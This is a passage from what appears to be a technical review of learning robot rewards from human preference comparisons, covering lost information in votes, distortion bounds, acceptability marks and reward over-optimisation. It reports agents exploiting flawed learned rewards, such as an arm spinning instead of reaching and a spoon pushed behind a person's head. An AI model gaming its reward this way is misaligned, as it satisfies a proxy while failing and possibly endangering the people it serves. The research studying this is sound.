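Most of the loss happens when people compare the options. If one person prefers A by 0.1 and another prefers B by 1, each adds one vote to the record. The votes contain ordinal information (which option each person prefers) but not cardinal information (how strongly they prefer it). Longer rankings have the same limitation, because a ranking of ten clips still gives only their order.

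The votes also don't show whether even the best option is acceptable. If everyone valued both gaits a tenth as much, all ten people would give the same answers, even though both gaits would be nearly useless and the engineers should probably start again. Comparisons have no zero point, so they also can't identify the constant added to the reward, which determines whether a robot finishes its task or loiters.

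People's reasons are lost at the same stage. The four object to the noise, so rubber feet might let the robot keep its quick gait, but the engineers can't tell from the votes alone whether they object to the noise or the speed. Nayak and colleagues collected reasons along with choices in their navigation task, but an ordinary comparison doesn't record reasons.

More information is lost when software combines the answers. A pooled result of "A wins 60 per cent" doesn't show who voted for B. It could come from six of ten people preferring A, or from all ten slightly preferring A and each choosing it six times out of ten. A majority label also discards the vote share and records only that A won. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair alone preserves the share as a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, but a model fitted to more clips may not match every vote share.

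Engineers can prevent the losses at this second stage by storing each answer with an identifier for the person who gave it. But if nobody asked people how strongly they preferred one behaviour to another, whether they found either acceptable, or why they ranked them as they did, no later step can recover that information.

### Why a score gap is not a strength of preference

The gap between two fitted scores depends on how evenly people's choices split and on an assumption about why they split, so it is not a reliable measure of how strongly people prefer one to the other. In the example, the fitted gap favours A by 0.41, although people on average value B more by 0.34.

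Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the problem with chatbot replies. Almost everyone would prefer a reply without an obvious spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. Because both preferences are nearly unanimous, a Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. It would also treat stopping a robot from scuffing the floor as equal in importance to stopping it from falling on people.

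Preference datasets rarely show how often people choose one option over another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the size of the gap between the two rewards comes from how the network generalises from other pairs.

The reward also depends on the assumed noise model. LiRE leaves the exponentials out of the usual formula. The two formulas can fit any set of choices equally well, since LiRE's scores are the exponentials of the usual scores, but they give the robot different rewards.

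Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that an engineer would need to know in advance how noise in the rankings relates to strength of preference, and that it is unclear when the two are consistently related. An annotator may waver because two clips are nearly equal in value, but also because the video is blurred or she has stopped paying attention.

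Whitfill and Slocum tested how much information the choices leave out. For more than 25,000 pairs of chatbot replies, they asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. They fitted one reward to these amounts and another to the choices alone, then used both to predict the amounts for new pairs. The squared error was 56 per cent smaller for the reward fitted to the amounts. This suggests that the choices omit information about how strongly people prefer a reply, though part of the advantage may arise because a model can't learn the scale of the payments from choices alone.

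They also argue that the Bradley–Terry model must be wrong because preference strengths don't follow a logistic distribution. This is less convincing, because the model describes the randomness in a single choice, not how preference strengths vary from one pair to the next.

### The same votes from different populations

Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares generally don't identify the option with the highest welfare, which is economists' term for the average benefit to a population. Even with only two options, unlimited data on vote shares generally wouldn't be enough to work out which has the higher welfare.

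A vote doesn't record how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose ten people always choose the option they value more. Six value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other four value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. A wins the vote 6–4 and has the higher average value, 0.80 against 0.24, so the majority's choice is the right one. If the six preferred A only slightly and the four preferred B strongly, the vote would still be 6–4, but B could have the higher average.

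One might hope that hesitation would reveal the strengths. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, so that someone who prefers A by 1 chooses it 73 per cent of the time. These two populations produce the same vote:

| Population | Preferences | Share of votes for A | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild agreement | Everyone prefers A by 0.41 | 60% | A by 0.41 |
| Strong minority | 80% prefer A by 1.1, 20% prefer B by 6 | 60% | B by 0.32 |

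In the second population, the large group chooses A 75 per cent of the time and the small group almost never does. Someone who prefers B by 6 already votes for it nearly every time, so preferring it by 12 hardly changes the vote. The average preference could be identified from the votes only if the chance of choosing A rose linearly with the strength of the preference, but the logistic curve flattens at both ends.

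### How much can the average suffer?

The data may not identify the best option, so theorists ask how bad the chosen one could be. They divide the best achievable average benefit by the average benefit obtained. For the ten people in the building, this ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. The standard measure, distortion, is the highest such ratio among all the populations that could have cast the same votes.

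Without further assumptions, the option that wins a majority vote can have far less total value than the one that loses. If six people value A at 0.001 and B at 0, and four value A at 0 and B at 1, A wins the vote even though B's total value is about 667 times as large.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtained much better guarantees by assuming that people hesitate. In their model, each person gives every option a value $u$ between 0 and 1, and prefers A to B with probability

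$$\text{logistic}\big(\beta\,[u(A)-u(B)]\big).$$

A larger $\beta$ means that people choose more reliably. Comparisons are unlimited, and the software draws the options in each pair independently at random. Someone who values A only 0.001 more than B now chooses almost at random, so six such people can't outvote four with strong feelings. The assumption also reverses the result for the two gaits. With $\beta=4.6$, the six would choose A 61 per cent of the time and the four would choose it 1 per cent of the time, so B would win with 63 per cent of the votes.

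Some loss is still unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person answers only one comparison and there are many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Maximal lotteries, the idea behind Nash learning, achieve exactly this limit. Ordinary Bradley–Terry learning, which picks the Borda winner, does worse. When $\beta$ is large, its distortion is at least about $\beta$, which is roughly twice the limit. Its distortion can't exceed the square of the limit. The table shows the values from these formulas for people of different reliability.

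| Chance of choosing an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | $\beta$ | Best guarantee for any rule | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 1.64 | 2.68 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues illustrate with the 1 per cent case and consider 2.34 a reasonable guarantee. It means that people get at least 43 per cent of the best possible average. The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because reliable people hesitate less, and hesitation is the only sign in these data of how strong a preference is.

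The proof that no rule can do better uses a population whose votes contain no useful information. Let $\beta$ be 4.6, and suppose there is a long list of gaits, one of which comes with a warning beep. About 10 per cent of people can't see the robot coming, so they value the beeping gait at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the beeping gait at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The large group's preference is weak and the small group's is strong, so the beeping gait gets half the votes against each other gait. Votes between any two of the other gaits also split evenly. Every comparison is therefore a tie, and a rule can find the beeping gait only by luck, even though its average value is 0.105 and the average for each of the others is 0.045.

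If each person answers several comparisons, a more elaborate rule might detect that the same few people keep choosing the beep. Even then, the limit applies to Bradley–Terry learning, Nash learning, and any other rule that rarely picks an option that loses every head-to-head vote.

The upper limit on distortion for Bradley–Terry learning also requires the two options in each pair to be drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues showed that distortion can be unlimited otherwise. Robot software that chooses informative questions doesn't draw the options independently, so the last column of the table doesn't apply to it, though the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

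They also found that when a penalty keeps a language model close to its original behaviour, the distortion of Bradley–Terry learning can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced this growth to a mismatch between the replies people compare and those the original model tends to give. Without a mismatch, and with limits on the size of the rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for the best possible rule.

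All these guarantees apply to the average over the whole population. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning does not extend to subgroups, so a robot could meet it and still provide no benefit to some minority.

### One judge is enough

The problem doesn't need several people who disagree. Suppose a delivery robot crosses three surfaces that it can't tell apart, so it has to use the same gait on all of them. Its owner values the results like this:

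| Surface | Fast gait | Careful gait |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Tile | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Ice | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The owner prefers the fast gait on two of the three surfaces, so her comparisons favour it, as if each surface counted as one vote, even though the careful gait is better on average.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this for language models. They assume that a judge with one consistent set of values makes unlimited, error-free comparisons, and that the algorithm can ask for more as it trains. The model has $m$ strategies for answering and can't recognise the best one for every query. For any such model and any training algorithm, there are values for which the trained model is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt m$. This holds even if the strategies' values add up to 1 for each query.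 A judge who hesitates doesn't necessarily reduce the loss, because if the judge chooses with probability proportional to value, as in LiRE's formula, and the values no longer have to add up to 1, the factor can grow in proportion to $m$.

The strategies most at risk are compromises like the careful gait, which rarely win a comparison but seldom do badly. For language models, Zhao and colleagues give the example of backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider its reasoning. They had another model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, compare correct answers to 50 reasoning questions with and without backtracking, and it chose the answers without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This is only indirect evidence about people, but comparisons seem likely to be biased against cautious robots too, because every clip shows the drawbacks of caution, while its benefit appears only in the rare clip where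 something goes wrong.

Whitfill and Slocum reached a related result with a shorter proof. Suppose one robot policy is better on stairs, another is better at doors, and the two are otherwise identical. Two possible owners agree on this, but one cares mainly about stairs and the other about doors. They give identical answers to every comparison, so an algorithm has to pick the same policy for both, and it will be wrong for one of them. Therefore no algorithm can always find a person's preferred policy from such comparisons. The proof doesn't show how much the person would lose.

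It also applies only to questions about one situation at a time. If the owner watched both policies on the stairs and at the doors and said which robot she would rather have, her answer would still be ordinal, but it would settle the matter. Whitfill and Slocum note that judging a whole chatbot this way might take someone weeks. A robot with only a few tasks would be much easier to judge.

### Is the worst case typical?

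These results show what comparisons can't guarantee, but they don't show how much people usually lose, because the proofs use values chosen to make the loss as large as possible.

Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, studied average losses instead. They assumed that each person's value for each option is an independent random draw from the same distribution. If the values are spread evenly over a range, such as 0 to 1, even picking an option at random achieves at least half the best average. But they found another distribution for which every voting rule's average loss grows in proportion to the number of options. In that case, almost all values are 0, and very occasionally one person values one option at 1. The rankings then consist almost entirely of arbitrary tie-breaking, so no rule does much better than chance.

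Average losses can therefore be large or small, depending on how values are distributed. Independent draws are also a poor model of how people judge robots, since nearly everyone prefers a robot that walks to one that falls over.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes, more optimistically, that ordinary reward learning does not usually fail just because users differ. That is a fair reading of its bounds, but the bounds are worst-case limits, not measurements of actual users.

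The ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every value in the example of the two gaits leaves everyone's preferences unchanged but reduces the ratio from 1.9 to 1.25.

The loss is probably small when people broadly agree, or when those who disagree have similar amounts at stake. It is more likely to be serious when a few people have much more at stake than the rest, such as people the robot might injure or keep awake.

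### Asking for a little more

Engineers can recover some of the missing information by collecting rankings as usual, then asking each person to assign numbers to a few of the options. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) summarises what this can achieve when people make no errors and the rule doesn't use chance. With $m$ options and no numbers, distortion can grow with $m^2$. With one number per person, it grows no faster than $m$, and with about $\log m$ numbers per person, no faster than $\sqrt m$. With about $\log^2 m$ per person, it stays below a fixed limit however many options there are.

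For short lists, that last figure can mean asking for as many numbers as there are options. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constant factors, it comes to 100 numbers for about 1,000 options, but 16 for 16 options. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019), which introduced the method, also assumes that people can answer accurately, whereas researchers use comparisons largely because people find it difficult to give scores.

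Whitfill and Slocum used money because its units are familiar and $5 is worth five times as much as $1. The amounts were hypothetical, and annotators said that stating one made each comparison take about 6 to 10 per cent longer. To see whether the amounts helped, they created pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 tests, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices alone.

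When they trained a full language model, it favoured the preferred reply about equally often with both methods (51.6 and 51.1 per cent of the time). But when they weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. Training on the amounts thus helped most where people cared most, but it did worse on matters of style. This is good evidence that people can usefully report how strong their preferences are, at least for text. To make annotators comparable, the team divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. For a robot that many people share, this would hide that some of them care more about its behaviour than others do.

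Engineers can also learn more from plain comparisons by asking different people about different trade-offs. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average value, if each person's value for an option is a weighted sum of its features and engineers can ask about any mixture of differences between features.

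This doesn't contradict the limit found by Gölz and colleagues, because it relies on stronger assumptions. Someone who cares slightly more about speed than noise will change their preference when the robot gets a little louder, while someone who cares mainly about speed won't. Varying the trade-off therefore reveals the balance of a person's weights but not how much they care overall, so Ge and colleagues give everyone's weight vector the same length. Robots would also struggle to demonstrate every possible trade-off.

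The software can also recover how much preferences vary between people if each person either makes a second comparison or says whether their preference in a single comparison is strong. An engineer can then choose a behaviour that people like slightly less on average if it treats them more equally. Either method would add little to the annotators' work.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions on the structure of their model, asking people to pick the best of three options instead of the better of two identifies essentially all the preferences in it. One intuition is that two options that appeal to the same people split those people's votes when they appear together. This method requires showing one more clip per question.

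The other option is to record how long people take to answer, since response times can indicate how strong a preference is. In the two-gait example, the six people with a slight preference might hesitate while the other four answer at once. Recording times requires no extra work from annotators, but with video the times would also depend on the length of the clips, when the important moment occurs, and any distractions.

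### Marking what is unacceptable

None of these comparison formats shows whether the winning behaviour is good enough. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked about this separately in *InterSocialBench*. They wrote 210 scenes about a companion robot at home and showed 40 of them to each of 100 people. The robot had up to 18 possible behaviours, such as comforting its user, keeping quiet company or going to its charging dock. In each scene, people marked behaviours as appropriate or inappropriate, or left them unmarked, and chose the one they liked best.

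In one scene, the robot's battery is low and it has to start a task in about 25 minutes. Of the 17 people who judged the scene, 14 considered docking appropriate and 11 made it their first choice. Twelve considered quiet companionship appropriate, but only one made it their first choice. Counting only first choices would make quiet companionship look almost worthless, although most people considered it appropriate.

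Xu and colleagues also tested simple ways of predicting the answers. The table shows how often each one picked a person's first choice and how often it picked something the person had marked as inappropriate.

| Method | First choice | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% | 37.3% |
| Most popular behaviour in other scenes | 15.4% | 44.7% |
| Votes from GPT-5.6-sol under 16 personalities | 41.0% | 11.7% |

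Picking the most popular behaviour matched people's first choices more often than random guessing did, but it also produced more unwanted behaviour. A reward built only from people's favourites could have the same fault without anyone noticing.

Acceptability marks would have helped the ten people in the building. If the six found both gaits acceptable and the four rejected A, the marks would show that all ten accept B and only six accept A. Caragiannis and Fehrs provide some theoretical support for such marks. They study a model with random values in which each option is worth either 1 or 0 to each person. There, the rankings plus one question per person about a single option keep the average loss below a fixed factor, but one question is not enough in the worst case.

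The marks can also show when people reject every option, which a forced comparison would hide. In 63 of the 4,000 answers, people marked their own first choice as inappropriate. Many of these may be slips, but some people may have disliked all the options. Xu and colleagues left these answers out of their main scores.

They also found that language models are a poor substitute for a varied group of people. With equal numbers of answers per scene, people chose 4.7 different behaviours on average, while the seven models they tested chose between 2.1 and 3.5, even when playing different personalities. An engineer who replaces annotators with a language model may therefore lose much of the disagreement before any votes are combined.

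When 99 people saw one of their scenes a second time, 56 changed their first choice. Some may have been careless, and others may have liked several behaviours about equally. For the second group, marks for acceptable behaviour might be steadier than first choices, but the team reports repeat results only for first choices.

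## Does the trained agent do what people ranked highest?

After training a robot on a reward learned from people's judgements, engineers still need to check whether the robot does what those people wanted. The most common check is held-out accuracy. Engineers set aside some of the comparisons before fitting the reward model, then count how often the model gives the preferred clip the higher score. A harder check is whether the model also ranks new behaviour correctly, particularly behaviour the robot learns during training. The most important check is whether people approve of the trained robot's behaviour when they watch it.

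A reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still produce a policy that nobody likes. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of clips in which a robot either walks or stumbles, and they prefer the walking. The robot's head is higher when it walks, so a model that measured only head height would predict nearly all the held-out comparisons correctly. A robot trained on that reward might learn to jump as high as it can. The held-out comparisons couldn't reveal the problem, because none of them includes a jump. New comparisons between jumping and walking would reveal it, and so would showing people the trained robot.

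### What agents have learned from people's comparisons

The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues gave good reason to think the method can work. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 synthetic comparisons they did slightly better. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents made real progress in most of the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues point out that 5,000 answers take roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. In the racing game Enduro, people's comparisons worked better than synthetic ones. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, but people tended to prefer clips in which it came closer to doing so.

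These results measure success by the game score or the simulator's reward, so they are evidence of approval only if people want what those numbers measure. The team also trained a few behaviours that had no true reward. The one-legged Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with the other cars, though changes in the background disrupted this. A head-height error seems unlikely to produce a clean backflip, so the backflip is good evidence that the learned rewards captured something people wanted. But the researchers judged the results by watching them, without a blind comparison.

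The agents did much worse when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agents maximised that part.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that having many error-free comparisons doesn't prevent this kind of failure. They used simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They produced runs of varying quality by replacing between none and all of an expert policy's actions with random ones. They then used the true reward to label the better run in each of 52,326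 pairs.

For each task, the team trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The last two columns show each policy's return under the learned reward.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned return, first policy | Learned return, second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
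| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the worse policy earned a higher learned reward than the better one. The learning algorithm had therefore not just failed to find good behaviour, since that behaviour would have earned less. Tien and colleagues call this problem reward misidentification.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin very fast. In the recorded runs, good states happened to have slightly higher spinning speeds, so the model had learned to give a small reward for spinning. An invented example shows why this barely affects accuracy. Suppose the learned reward is

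$$\hat r = -\text{distance} + 0.1 \times \text{spin speed},$$

and in the recordings both quantities range from 0 to 1. Spinning can add at most 0.1, so it changes the order only when two arms are about equally far from the target. But if the trained arm can reach a spin speed of 50, it earns 5 from spinning, while moving to the target can never earn it more than 1. The arm gains most by ignoring the target.

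The feeding robot went wrong in a different way. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction was almost always an improvement. The model learned to reward that movement instead of a shorter distance to the mouth, so the robot pushed the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

The reaching arm performed much better when the team removed inputs that didn't affect the true reward, such as the speed of each joint. This didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position does matter and the model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Hiding relevant information was harmful. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. A policy with the same limited view succeeded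 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward.

Larger datasets helped in some tasks and not others. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6 to 60 per cent, but the reaching arm's success rate never exceeded 10 per cent and its true return fell. For the simulated HalfCheetah, the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was a direct input to the model. Reward misidentification therefore seems most likely when good behaviour depends on several things, such as when a robot must be quick, steady and safe around people.

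All the labels were synthetic, but human labels would probably not have prevented the problem. When Tien and colleagues added several kinds of simulated human error, the policies got much worse while held-out accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5 per cent.

### Adding people's reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, collect a short reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger", to find out which difference between two clips mattered to the annotator. Their method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to restrict which features of a clip can explain the choice, whereas the navigation study described earlier trained a network to predict people's reasons.

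A neural network describes each clip $\tau$ with a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$, and a language model turns the reason into another list, $\psi$. The software splits the description into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

If a clip's description were (3, 4), for the size and colour of a cube, and the reason were (1, 0), the part aligned with the reason would be (3, 0) and the remainder would be (0, 4). The loss trains the aligned part to predict the annotator's choice. In the stricter of two versions, it also penalises any difference between the two clips' scores that comes from the remainder, so colour could no longer explain why the annotator preferred one clip.

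The main test used simulated arms that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always the same colour within each task, so colour alone identified the right cube. The team then swapped the colours. All the methods were at least 94 per cent accurate before the swap. The table shows how often they chose correctly afterwards, when the reward model had learned from the picking and placing tasks.

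| Method | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, one task at a time | 54% | 83% |
| Bradley–Terry, both tasks together | 60% | 82% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82% | 94% |

The advantage was larger when the model worked from camera images. On picking, the Bradley–Terry model fell to 17 per cent, far below chance, because it had relied on colour. ReCouPLe reached 71 per cent after training on two tasks and 96 per cent after training on four. Without images, ReCouPLe was slightly worse than its rivals at pulling cubes in the four-task test. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it still reached 78 per cent on picking, so annotators may not need to explain every answer.

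Hwang and colleagues also trained policies on these rewards, and the policies trained with ReCouPLe succeeded more often after the colour swap. On a new task for which the model had seen no comparisons, ReCouPLe made policies succeed up to twice as often.

This is a promising fix for the spinning arm's problem, where the reward came from an irrelevant feature. It might not help the feeding robot, because "the spoon is closer to the mouth" identifies the right feature but doesn't specify that going past the mouth is bad. The experiments also favoured the method, because a program generated both the preferences and the reasons. People may give vague reasons or leave out the one that mattered. And the policies learned from fixed recordings, so they had less opportunity to discover strange behaviour than an agent that explores freely.

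### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Training tends to steer an agent towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. If the model's scores are right on average but some are too high and others too low, the behaviour with the highest score is likely to be one whose score is too high. The more behaviours the agent tries, the larger the error it can find. Training also leads the agent to behaviour that nobody has ranked, where the model's scores are guesses. The result is over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true return falls.

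*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026) measured this in simulated robots that plan their movements as they go. At each step, the planner generates 256 short sequences of actions, which are random variations on what a policy trained to imitate recordings would do. The reward model scores the sequences, and the robot carries out the first action of their weighted average. A harder search puts more of the weight on the sequences with the highest scores. The table shows the true return as the search gets harder.

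| Task and source of the reward | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Running, true reward | 884 | 980 |
| Running, crowd comparisons | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic comparisons | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic comparisons | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic comparisons | 977 | 319 |

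Searching harder improved results when the agent used the true reward for running, but usually worsened them when it used a learned reward. More comparisons fixed this in the drawer task but not in the plate task. Across the experiments, hard search reduced the true return by up to 76 per cent, while the learned reward's held-out accuracy stayed between 75 and 97 per cent.

One of the two researchers made 300 drawer comparisons without knowing which clip was which. Leaving out ties, these answers agreed with the true ranking 97.6 per cent of the time. With the reward model learned from them, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under the gentlest search, but never under harder search. The copied policy, which used no reward model, opened it in all ten runs. The planner had a perfect simulator, so bad predictions of how the drawer would move can't explain the failure. On the plate task,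 human labels held up better than synthetic ones.

Bakshi and Bose also derived a limit on how far the reward model can mislead the planner. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the improvement over an average plan that the reward model predicts, and $\Delta$ the true improvement. If the planner gives equal weight to the best $k$ of $N$ plans, then

$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le \sigma_e\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1},$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the model's errors across the plans.

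For example, suppose the predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5. Averaging the best 128 of 256 plans gives a predicted improvement of about 0.8, and the error is at most 0.5, so the robot is sure to gain at least 0.3. Picking the single best plan raises the predicted improvement to about 2.8, but the error can now be as large as 8. In this worst case, nearly all the error falls on the chosen plan, but a search for the highest score is the kind of process that would choose such a plan.

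Planners and trained policies differ, but both choose behaviour using a learned reward. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies rewards computed from robot video, also warns that a reward's accuracy in ranking fixed recordings only imperfectly predicts what happens after optimisation.

### Do the usual remedies work?

Repeated ranking deals with the cause most directly, because annotators judge the robot's new behaviour. In the planning experiments, labelling the planner's own trajectories helped more than any other remedy, and the Pong results also suggest that repeated ranking helps. But when Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of fresh comparisons, each including ten new runs of the latest policy, the policy remained poor despite very low test error. Fresh rankings seem necessary for most tasks, but they may not be enough.

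Another remedy is an ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting settings. Where the models disagree, their predictions are probably unreliable, and the engineer can lower the reward there to keep the robot away. But the models may all be wrong in the same way. If every recorded feeding run approaches from the front, they could all reward positions behind the person's head too. Bakshi and Bose found that ensembles helped in some settings and did worse in others. *PIRA* (2025), a paper about language models, likewise describes ensembles as partial protection.

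Engineers can also limit how far the policy moves from behaviour that people have compared. Bakshi and Bose proposed a rule that uses 100 extra ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals to estimate the reward model's error, then restricts the search accordingly. This was the safest remedy they tested, keeping 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. That is far better than failing to open the drawer at all, but slightly worse than running the copied policy without the reward model. The rule also can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the extra pairs.

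Some limits on an agent's behaviour can make it perform worse. Tien and colleagues trained a network to tell recorded behaviour from new behaviour and penalised the agent for anything that looked new. This lowered performance, apparently because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty as well as the reward.

### Can synthetic labellers stand in for people?

Much of the evidence in this field comes from synthetic labellers that pick the clip with the higher true return. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tests how well they represent people, using a simulated two-legged robot trained to stand, walk and run. More than 2,000 people took part. Fifty of them judged each pair of clips, and the most common answer became the label.

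In the first round, people and the program judged the same clips. They agreed on 71 per cent of pairs when the goal was standing, 75 per cent for walking and 58 per cent for running. The table shows the trained robots' returns as a share of the returns from training on the true reward.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last round of questions | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
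| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Robots trained on people's labels did about as well as those trained on synthetic labels until the last round, even though the labels often differed. People's labels worked better at first, with the walking robot reaching 0.87 after one round, compared with 0.69 with synthetic labels. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call two clips equal. A tie is a sensible answer when both clips show aimless flailing, but the program that made the synthetic labels always chose one clip, however small the difference in return.

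They attribute the later gap to people finding it harder to guide a robot that is already close to the goal. This may be right, but the annotators agreed with each other more in the later rounds, and training only on the pairs with the most agreement didn't produce better policies. People may instead have wanted something slightly different from what the true reward measured. That reward both produced the synthetic labels and measured the results, so a robot that stood the way people preferred would lose points wherever their preferences differed from it. People may also judge the quality of a robot's decisions instead of adding up its rewards, as the delivery-game experiments suggested.

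In the published example, the robot trained to walk from people's comparisons was running, with both feet off the ground at times. This can't be seen from its return on the walking task, so approval would have been a useful extra measure.

### A drone that learned to loop

The difference between scoring well and pleasing people is especially clear in acrobatics, where style matters a lot. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their method, REC, trains an ensemble of reward models and uses their disagreement to make the predicted preferences less certain and to add a bonus for visiting states where the models disagree. This bonus is the opposite of the cautious use described above, because it encourages the drone to explore, so that annotators can judge the new behaviour later.

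With 1,000 synthetic comparisons, REC achieved 88.4 per cent of the return of a policy trained on an expert-written reward, while an older preference-based method achieved 55.2 per cent. These are averages over three training runs, and the results varied so much between runs that the difference between the two methods is only about 1.4 times its standard error. REC may well be better, but three runs are too few to establish that.

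The more basic problem is that the percentages measure performance on the handwritten reward, which also produced the synthetic labels, rather than people's preferences. When one person compared 1,000 pairs of simulated flights, the reward matched their choices only 60.7 per cent of the time, excluding ties. That person had also designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Some of the pairs may have been close calls, since the software chose some of them because its models disagreed about them. Even so, earning 88.4 per cent of this reward is weak evidence that people would like the flying.

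The policy trained on the person's own comparisons provides better evidence. After less than five hours of labelling and training, it flew the loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. The same method was also used to train a vertical figure of eight, for which nobody had written a reward. But the annotator chose which saved version of the policy to use, and Merk and colleagues report no comparison in which other people judged the flights. They also mention that viewers can't see qualities such as energy use, and that a manoeuvre can look different from another angle.

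### Measuring agreement between a reward and a ranking

Training a policy is expensive, so engineers would like to reject bad rewards beforehand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. It measures how closely the order that a reward gives to a set of trajectories matches a person's full or partial ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula for pairwise preferences as

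$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ pairs that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

Suppose an annotator ranks four gaits A, B, C, D, and a reward ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. If the reward gave B and C the same return, the coefficient would be $5/\sqrt{6\times5}$, or 0.91.

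The coefficient varies widely between methods and tasks. Kharyal and colleagues calculated it for several learned rewards, using trajectories from each agent's training and the simulator's reward in place of a person.

| Method | Two-legged walking | Cheetah running | Humanoid standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE (pairwise comparisons) | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Earlier rating method | 0.26 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
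| R4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

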